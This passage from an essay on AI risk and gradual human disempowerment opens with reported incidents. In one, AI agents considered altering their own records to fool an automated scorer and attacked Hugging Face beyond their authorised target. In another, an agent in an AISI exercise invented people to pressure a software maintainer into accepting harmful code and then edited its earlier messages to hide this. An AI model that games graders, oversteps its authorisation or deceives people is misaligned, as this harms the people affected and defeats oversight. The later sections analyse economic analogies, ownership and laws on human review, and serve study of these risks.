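For roughly 60 of the 100, the main reason was to learn how the scoring program worked, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. The text an agent writes while it works may also give an incomplete account of why it acts.

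The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but believed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the records contained small alterations. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

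"Careless" understates what the agents did, because they often acknowledged that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server", which did not include Hugging Face, but such thoughts very rarely stopped them. Still, the people at Hugging Face were more like the villagers downstream from the factory than the supervisor in the blackmail story. The agents wanted what was on the company's computers, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe any plan to deceive or pressure its staff.

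The incident also counts against the idea that agents value their own survival above all. Many ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances so that others could learn something. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated until others persuaded it to go ahead, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Some agents recruited volunteers. Bostrom had anticipated something like this, arguing that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy and more reason to preserve the goal that the copies share.

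The incident offers only a hint of how the agents would have responded to people who tried to stop them. A large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. Some of those noted that they had lost access, one decided to wait for it to come back, and another considered how to get a replacement password. They do not seem to have understood that people had intervened.

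One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found hiding information useful. Both could be right, because the theory predicts danger from this sort of effort.

### The maintainer who said no

In the second incident, a person blocked an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running an exercise in which agents tried to break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet against real people or organisations.

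| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in about 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The first figure is less reliable because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left behind material that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The other five models never did this, but each had only about nine runs.

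In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to an open-source software project, where a maintainer, usually a volunteer, has to approve any change. The agent looked into who the maintainers were, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited what it had written earlier to make it look harmless, and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

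This is the clearest real case of an AI system treating a person as an obstacle. The maintainer was a human in the loop, and the agent made a plan for dealing with that particular person. The agent had no grievance against the maintainer and would presumably have dropped the plan once the code was accepted.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task. Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior". The term suits an agent that fulfils a request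 in a way nobody intended, but it suits the cover-up less well, because an agent that had merely misunderstood its instructions would have had no reason to make its earlier messages look innocent.

This evidence calls for caution, partly because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking, so members of the public were not using models in this state. The agent might also have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, since the exercise was full of simulated computers. AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed. If the agent believed the maintainer was fictional, its deception is weaker evidence that it treats people as obstacles than if it knowingly deceived a real person, though the maintainer would have been no better off.

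There is now some direct evidence for a mild version of premise 6, in which an AI agent sometimes tries to deceive a person who is preventing it from finishing a task. No system used force against anyone in these cases, and in the real incidents the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, through subgoals that nobody had approved. The more alarming version, in which systems remove people who might interfere in future, still rests on the theory and on stories like the one about the supervisor.

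AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

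## What do horses, gorillas and ants tell us?

People who worry about AI often compare humans with animals. Horses represent workers who lose their economic value, gorillas represent a species that depends on a more capable one, and ants represent creatures that are harmed because nobody considers them. A good comparison can show that something is possible, or that a reassuring argument is weaker than it sounds, but none of these can prove what will happen to people.

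### How America lost its horses

The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse comparison famous. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses it to show how output per worker can mislead. If harvests stay the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises, so horses seem more productive even as they become less worth keeping. Similarly, the number of calls per telephone operator grows without limit as the number of operators falls towards zero. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that an economy still needs its workers.

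Leontief thought computers differed from earlier machines. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his 1982 argument that machines had until then replaced human muscle, but were starting to take over the work of the nervous system. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, quote his 1983 prediction that the human role in production was "bound to diminish", as the role of horses had.

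For a long time, new technology did not reduce demand for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. An observer in 1900 could have cited this growth as evidence that horses would always be needed.

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960 it had fallen by about 89%, to fewer than 3 million. The number of horses working off the farm, mostly in cities, fell by the same proportion in only 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives figures showing that the decline on farms began slowly and then sped up.

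| Period | Fall in farm horses and mules | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1940 | 44% | 2.9% |
| 1940 to 1950 | 46% | 6% |
| 1950 to 1958 | 57% | 10% |

Farm horses stayed in use longer partly because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The price of a grown horse also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, after adjusting for inflation, and feed became cheaper, so horses could compete with tractors for longer. Some farmers kept their old horses out of affection.

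The number of farms with horses was a poor guide to how much those farms needed them. In 1940, nearly 72% of American farms still had horses or mules, but tractors already supplied about 65% of the pulling power. Employment figures could be misleading in the same way if people kept their jobs while their work mattered less and less.

The economy did not suffer when machines replaced horses. In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) estimate that mechanising farm production raised American GDP by more than 8%. Part of the gain came from land that no longer had to grow feed. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and the cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Once a tractor could do the work, a horse was a hindrance, because its owner could use those three acres to grow something to sell. Barnett's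 forecast that AI could outbid people for farmland describes much the same process.

But horses mostly disappeared because their owners stopped breeding them. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeding fell almost in step with the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one. Slaughter equalled only 6% of the fall in horse numbers in 1940, but nearly half in 1956. The comparison with humans is weak here, because nobody owns people or decides for them how many children to have. A collapse in the value of human work would not make the population collapse in the same way.

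### Why people might do better than horses

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok offers the best-known defence of human workers in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He argues that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, while AI will be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. He concludes that people can specialise in the tasks where AI is only slightly better, because they have a comparative advantage there.

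The history of farming does not support his account of horses. For decades tractors were much better at some jobs than others, and horses did specialise in the rest. Then manufacturers introduced a general-purpose tractor in 1924 and rubber tyres in 1932, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What About the Horses?* adds that engines replaced most horses even though horses could reproduce, find their own food, heal and learn new skills, and engines could not. Tractors' uneven abilities delayed the replacement of horses, and the same may happen with AI and people. The length of the delay depends on how quickly developers fill the gaps in what AI can do.

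Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. The tractor is a good test of this because it displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had saved the work of about 1.7 million farm workers, or 27% of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Many people who left farming could learn other jobs, but plough horses had little other work to do. This is evidence that people are more adaptable than horses.

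However, a tool helps workers only while it still requires their labor. Horses also benefited from human inventions. A horse on a canal towpath could pull roughly fifty times as much as it could on a road. Canal boats still needed horses to pull them, but engines later replaced the horses. AGI, as defined here, could drive the tractor and also do the job that the farm worker moved to. Tabarrok admits that his argument would be in trouble if robots with roughly human intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to economic growth, though he thinks this is unlikely.

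His last reason is that people own AI and will spend their gains on things other people make. He points out that search engines made office workers far more productive, but those workers spend the extra money on restaurants and health care, not on searching. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also note that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Their example is Alaska, whose citizens voted two to one for a fund that saves part of the state's oil revenue. In 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884.

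Most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone earned the same return on it, people in that half would get about a tenth of the average income. The economy would have to grow tenfold per person to bring them up to today's average, so they would have to rely on their votes rather than their wealth.

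Leontief himself had reached a similar conclusion, writing in 1979 that "Human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and government support for family incomes. The lasting mass unemployment he feared had not arrived four decades later. The horse comparison is therefore a poor forecast, but it refutes the argument that human work is safe because it has survived every machine so far.

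### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem because the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and gorillas have not fared well as a result.

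Dependence does not always end badly. About 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains in the early 1980s. The total population, including those in Uganda's Bwindi forest, is now above 1,000, thanks to guards, vets and tourists who pay to see them. Grauer's gorillas, in eastern Congo, declined by more than half after the mid-1990s as war and mining spread through their forests. The gorillas' own behaviour had little to do with this difference.

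The comparison is less convincing if it assumes that people gained this power through intelligence alone. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time gorillas had little to fear from it. Human brains have not grown in the past 10,000 years, but people have learned to farm, write, make guns and cooperate by the millions. An intelligent person without this accumulated knowledge can be nearly helpless. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well, probably in part because they did not know how to prepare a local plant safely.

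In a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of learning from others. This suggests that individual cleverness matters less than the ability to build on what others know.

A single brilliant machine would therefore have less of an advantage over humanity than humanity has over gorillas, because it would face billions of people who already have laws, weapons, factories and libraries. But AI could acquire the other sources of human power as well. Language models learn from much of what people have written, and developers can copy a trained system, which they can't do with an experienced engineer. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can also cooperate in large numbers. The gorilla problem would become serious if many such systems also controlled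 the factories, power stations and weapons that give people their advantage now.

Russell does not conclude that people are doomed. He wants developers to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and he helped develop the off-switch game.

### Ants and the dam

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to explain why a machine would not need to hate people to harm them. In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), he imagines someone who has nothing against ants but runs a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill and drowns them. Hawking thought the real danger from AI was that it would be competent at pursuing goals that differ from ours.

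The harm in this example is a side effect, so it does not fit the case of the agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer. Powerful builders also do not always ignore weaker creatures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year, and the valley flooded. The law protected the fish for as long as people wanted it to, and the fish had no part in either decision.

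Hawking's example also leaves out trade. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, inspecting foundations or driving other insects off crops. By her rough estimate, a million ants could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People can't hire the ants because nobody can explain the offer to them, and the ants might not remember it long enough to keep their side.

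People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which may take a machine fewer resources than a fight. Trade may not need much language. Macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and return them for food.

The monkeys can bargain because they have something the tourists want back. Suppose an AI system wants to flood a valley and could pay the residents 10 to leave. If it floods the valley without asking, they might stop the project, which would cost it 50. Paying is cheaper on average only if their chance of stopping it is above 20%. A system that cared only about its project would stop paying once it became strong enough to push that chance below 20%, however well everyone communicated. It would keep paying if it counted the residents' losses as its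 own, or if a law it could not evade made it pay.

Being able to communicate with dam builders can save people's lives without giving them the power to stop the dam. China moved more than a million people to make way for the Three Gorges Dam. The authorities could tell them to leave, so unlike Hawking's ants, they did not drown. They received new homes or compensation, which many considered inadequate, but they could not veto the dam.

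Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't. The economists Benzell and Fradkin connect the ant comparison with comparative advantage in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell shares the worry that AI could use up scarce materials. Even so, he sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin sees about an 80% chance.

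### Servants, livestock and pets

A more optimistic argument is that a superior AI would keep people because they are useful. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock points out that people already work late to build AI's chips, power stations and data centres. An AI trying to get more of them would struggle to find better or cheaper help. He also thinks AI would have little reason to compete with people for the Earth, because machines work best in a cold vacuum, while people need a warm, wet planet.

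Stock is right that removing people today would be disastrous for any AI system that needed electricity. But the same extract imagines a century in which people train robots to do everything humans do, after which the machines would no longer need human servants. Butler saw this problem in 1863. The move to space is also a long way off, since data centres now stand on land, draw power from the same grids as homes and often use water for cooling.

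Even if Stock is right, his argument supports little more than survival, as the history of livestock shows. Cattle and pigs are numerous because they are useful to people. Farm animals make up about 60% of the weight of all mammals on Earth, people about 36%, and wild mammals 4%. But farmers decide where their animals live, which of them breed and when they die, usually at about six weeks for a chicken raised for meat.

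Owners controlled nearly every part of working horses' lives, even when the animals were at the height of their economic importance and indispensable to American farms. In 1920 the United States had more than 8 million geldings, or castrated males, and only 129,000 stallions. This weakens the idea that people are safe as long as they are needed. Workers gained influence when they could withhold their labour or threaten a ruler, and horses could do neither in an organised way.

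Pets live much better than most livestock, and horses have partly become pets. A survey counted about 5.3 million horses, mules and other equines in the United States in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. A well-loved dog lives comfortably, but its owner chooses its food, neuters it and decides when to end its life. People in a similar position could be healthy, entertained and fond of the AI systems that looked after them. They would still be disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' relative sense, and their comfort would last only as long as those systems kept providing it.

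### People design, train and own AI

People decide which AI systems to build, what to reward in training and when to switch them off, and they can own shares in the companies that build them. Horses had no such control over engines and no stake in them, and the same is true of gorillas with humans and ants with dams. This is the most important difference between people and the animals in these comparisons, though it weakens some of the comparisons more than others.

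Developers' influence over AI systems weakens the gorilla comparison most. Gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans would want, whereas developers can train a system to care about people, test it and discard it if it fails. How much this helps depends on whether their tests reveal what the system has learned. A system that can recognise a test would be much harder to check, which would leave people closer to the gorillas' position.

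People can include their own welfare in a machine's goal, which ants could never do with an engineer's. Hawking's ant comparison is therefore a narrower warning, but still a fair one, about whatever people forget to include.

How well the horse comparison applies to people depends on who owns the machines. An Econlib reply to the economist Robin Hanson compares people who own robots to the main shareholders of General Motors, who control the company although they never assemble a car. That argument is good for owners, but someone who owns nothing and lives by working isn't protected by other people's ownership of the AI. For that person, the horse comparison remains nearly as strong unless governments share out the income.

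In the livestock comparison, people are currently the breeders and AI systems are the livestock. People would start to move into the livestock's position if they handed over the breeder's role, and AI developers already share part of that role with their own systems. Legal ownership may last longer, but it gives people control only while courts and officials enforce it and the systems obey.

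## What could keep people in charge once they are not needed?

Even if AI could do nearly all work and organisations had every reason to hand decisions to it, people might stay in charge. AI might still depend on them, or they might own it. The law might reserve some decisions for them, they might resist the change, or AI systems might serve their interests faithfully. Premise 7 is that none of these safeguards will hold. Most of them are easier to set up while employers and governments still need people.

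### How long will AI need people?

AI still needs people to mine its raw materials, run its chip factories and repair its power stations. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how long that will last between Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who made "obsolescence" a common word in discussions of this risk, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots.

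Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and keep increasing their numbers without any human work, physical or mental. She thinks such systems are more likely than not to exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that such systems will never exist. The date matters because AI systems that still depended on people could not wipe them out without ruining themselves.

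Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because of their poor software, which AI companies are quickly improving. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee once expected Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger but its robots were still uncommon, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

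Durability strongly affects how many robots are working at once. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so that might be enough. But if a motor in each robot's elbow failed after a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 100,000 robots would be working at any time in the tenth year.

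Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, meaning what workers know but have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chips are scarce and making more of them is very profitable. She also expects AI to become so good at learning that it can work out the rest by trial and error.

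Lee's examples are the better evidence of how new machines have spread so far. But they come from businesses that had to make a profit as they grew. A government that feared losing a war might pay for robots that no business would buy. Cotra's ten-year forecast relies on a large rise in general intelligence, and if that doesn't happen, ten years will look much too short.

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Both would look at the number and quality of humanoid robots that factories make, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra would also track the quality of robotic hands and how much of the work in chip and power production is already automated. They would disagree if specialised robots spread quickly while humanoid robots remained rare. Cotra would still count the automation as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would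 take it as a sign that people remain essential for the last 1% to 5% of each job.

### Being needed without being in charge

Both of them think AI could run a society while it still needed people for physical work. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. They would have no say, even though their work was indispensable. Lee hopes nobody would put up with this, but thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people.

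Even if AI systems still depend on people, that might also protect only a few of them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running, and thirty million would be less than 0.4% of humanity. These workers could strike on behalf of everyone else, but they might prefer to bargain for themselves. Cotra thinks that automation could eventually reduce their number to thousands, and an AI system might then need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee expects the number to remain far higher, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole when a machine fails.

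On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three points an industry would pass on the way to full automation. "Adequacy" is when machines can produce anything at all without people. "Parity" is when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" is when output would rise if the people left. In the bottle factory's notation, these are *M* > 0, *M* > *H* and *M* > *T*, so supremacy is when people become a hindrance to a whole industry.

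By this standard even farming still depends entirely on people, because without them the tractors would stand idle. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. But she points out that nobody will notice adequacy when it arrives, since no company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it. A society that planned to set up its other safeguards once AI stopped needing people could therefore easily start too late.

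### Would owning AI be enough?

If people owned all the AI, they could live on its profits whether or not it needed them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that they would gradually lose that ownership even if the transition to AI were peaceful. He compares people to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their dominance over the next 100 to 200 years.

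Millidge thinks the aristocrats failed partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories. Most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in, so investors can't solve this problem by buying a little of everything. Owners also struggle to charge what their capital is worth. A landowner knew what a farmer could pay for a field but not how much a factory on it would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems manage companies and act faster than the owners can follow.

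His most general argument is that any leak of wealth from people to AI systems compounds. Suppose people own everything at first and the economy then doubles ten times. With each doubling, part of the gain on people's capital goes to AI systems, which keep all the gains on what they already own.

| Part of people's gains that leaks | People's share of wealth after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
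|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge uses a leak of 1% to show that people's share must shrink, but in this calculation the economy would have to double about 138 times before that share halved, and no economy on Earth could grow that much. His argument therefore needs much larger leaks. He thinks these are likely because he estimates that established owners of capital have usually captured less than half of the value in periods like this. The last row matches his overall forecast, in which people become far richer than today but still lose control of the economy.

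Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. David Duvenaud also uses the aristocracy as a warning. He told Wiblin that he thinks English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

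Another reader made the more damaging objection that aristocrats lost ground to industrialists who were working for themselves. If AI systems were loyal to their owners and as capable as any disloyal rivals, it would be as if some of the industrialists and workers had worked to enrich the aristocrats. Wealth can pass to AI only if some AI systems keep what they earn. Millidge accepts much of this, since his own remedy is to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. He sees little commercial reason to build systems that can do these things. A reader disagreed, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is usually worth more than one who can't.

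Even if humanity as a whole kept its capital, most people might have very little of it. The economist Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's argument that rich people's capital grows faster because they save more of their income and can hire better money managers. For example, $1,000 grows to about $11,500 after 50 years at 5% interest, and to about $29,500 at 7%. This inequality matters more if most income comes from capital, because a person without capital would then depend on others choosing to share.

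### Living on other people's money

In the best case, sharing wealth would be very cheap for the rich. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If their wealth doubled every six months, the 16 doublings would take eight years. Governments could also pay a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

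The main weakness of a basic income is that people would depend on whoever pays it. Duvenaud argues that a society living on such payments might also become less tolerant. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually takes nothing from them, but if the government divides a fixed sum, a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Each group would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less support, and the government would have to judge between their claims.

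A government could avoid some of this by paying everyone the same amount. People might also work together to increase the total, as Duvenaud concedes. But people would still depend on the government for the payments. In Duvenaud's example, land has grown scarce and a family lives on an acre that could support computers running millions of digital minds. The people or machines in charge might come to see the family's claim to that acre as selfish.

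Owning shares in AI companies would make people less dependent on a government's annual decisions. But if they can sell their shares, some will sell too cheaply, perhaps on the advice of a persuasive AI. If the law forbids sales, the state keeps control over an important part of what people own. Shares also give most people little influence over a company's managers, as Millidge points out, so they would protect people's incomes better than their power.

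### Taxing the use of AI

Governments would need another way to fund these payments once wages no longer provided much tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a "token tax" in *Position*. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and many AI companies charge customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged.

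The companies that run the data centres would check how many tokens an AI company had used. If they couldn't verify a count from outside, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, auditors would inspect the system itself. A government would collect the tax where the customer is, so a country without AI companies could still raise money from AI. This is an advantage over taxing profits, which companies can move abroad.

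The token tax would apply only when someone uses AI as a final consumer, because taxing businesses' use of AI could discourage investment. That exemption could become a serious problem in an economy like the one in Scott Alexander's scenario, where automated companies mostly trade with one another. Such an economy could use enormous amounts of AI and owe almost no token tax. Irwin and colleagues also list users running models on their own machines as an unsolved problem. They consider the objections that the tax might slow innovation, that the countries with the leading AI companies could block it, and that a tax on computing operations might work better.

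A token tax would not solve the political problem because, if it worked, a government could raise plenty of money without its citizens' labour. People who compare automated economies with oil states worry about this. Irwin and colleagues recognise the danger and want governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. An early law might help if it also fixed how the money would be spent and gave citizens a way to enforce it.

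### Laws that reserve decisions for people

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, so that a person can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign someone with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

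California went further for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use it if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The worker must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data. The law does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it.

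Legislators weakened the requirement before they passed it. When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office said in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* that it would require "independent verification", and a California Legislature analysis of one version refers to an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer. But the final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the AI. It is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill would have covered hiring and promotion as well, and protected independent contractors.

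PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California has also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of licensed professionals.

### Does a signature amount to control?

Suppose an attendance system wrongly records that a worker missed ten shifts, and an AI recommends dismissing her based on that record. A manager who checks the recommendation against the same record will find ten missed shifts and approve the dismissal. He would discover the mistake only by asking her or her colleagues. The law allows him to look at other evidence but does not seem to require it.

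A reviewer has real control if she sometimes reaches a different decision from the AI's and her decision stands. That requires time, information that does not come only from the AI, and a job that is safe if she says no. An employer could test for the first two by planting fictional cases, as airports do with their screeners. If a reviewer approves all 200 real cases she sees in a year, either the AI is excellent or she is not reading them. Also approving ten fictional cases that an attentive reader would reject would show that she is not reading them.

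Firms can afford human review where decisions are rare and a delay costs little. A firm with 1,000 employees that dismisses 50 of them a year and spends three hours reviewing each case would need 150 hours, less than a tenth of one person's working year. Requiring a person to approve each of the thousands of decisions that a factory's software makes in a day would cost far more. Laws requiring human review are therefore most likely to last where they do little to make firms less competitive, so they may protect individual workers well without giving people much control of the economy.

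Sahoo suggests requiring people to deliberate on major government decisions, even if they would decide no better than an AI, because they lose the ability to govern if they never practise it. He would also give long-term planning agencies constitutionally protected budgets, so that politicians could not spend the money on the latest emergency. This is one of the few proposals that accept slower decisions in order to keep people involved, but a country with a faster rival might abandon it in a crisis.

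Another approach is to make people answerable for AI decisions without having them approve each one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Each would have a secure digital certificate, and an AI could not sign a contract or spend the company's money without it. Courts could then trace any official action to an owner. The company would hold the money and compute that its AI managers needed for their goals, so the threat of a fine would give them a reason to obey the law even if they had no respect for it.

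The proposal would make it much easier to find out who is responsible, which is difficult when many copies of several AI systems work together. But it would also allow AI managers to build up resources through companies that their owners barely understand, which is very similar to what Millidge wants to prevent. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections they have to answer. Owners who must pay for damage have a reason to supervise their companies, but they can do so only if they understand what the AI is doing.

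### Will people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people would do about it. He mainly criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies growing rich from AI and using the money to buy favourable policies. Jedlička objects that they omit feedback that reduces it, such as people losing their jobs, organising and forcing a government to slow automation down.

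Jedlička gives many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He thinks future protests could be stronger because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. If the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, it may also demand limits on AI, even if bad management was the real cause.

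Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere at once. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself arrives.

This is a good criticism of any forecast that assumes people will stay passive, but it does not show that they would win. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs and investments depend on it, which could divide societies into hostile camps. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI, but the studios still needed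 writers, so the strike cost them money. The two cases suggest that resistance works best while people are still needed.

Sahoo expects citizens to stay passive rather than revolt. He argues that governments concentrate on visible emergencies and neglect slow changes, and that AI systems that select news to attract attention will make this worse. In his scenario, agencies move their experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis until nobody is left who could recognise a slow loss of control. Elections continue and parliaments still vote on budgets, but AI systems make the important decisions. His simulation rests on the same assumptions, so it can't show whether citizens would stay passive.

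Both could be right about different losses. Workers know when they lose their jobs, and politicians know that those workers vote. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes that Newsom signed the laws weeks before the midterm elections. One of them will make job losses easier to see. From January 2027, employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must also disclose whether automation is a substantial cause and which tasks they are automating, and the state will publish summaries. No one gets a similar notice when a company's reviewers stop reading what they approve, or when a hospital stops training the doctors who could check its AI. Most of the pauses by developers in 2026 also followed incidents that outsiders could see.

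### AI advisers that work for their users

People might not have to notice every danger themselves if AI systems could warn them. One argument against worrying that 80,000 Hours lists is that advanced systems may help people deal with this risk if developers avoid the other risks from AI. For example, an AI adviser could read every new housing law, tell a tenant which ones threatened her home, negotiate with her landlord, and write to her representative. Duvenaud agrees that politicians who use AI advisers may serve voters better, at least at first.

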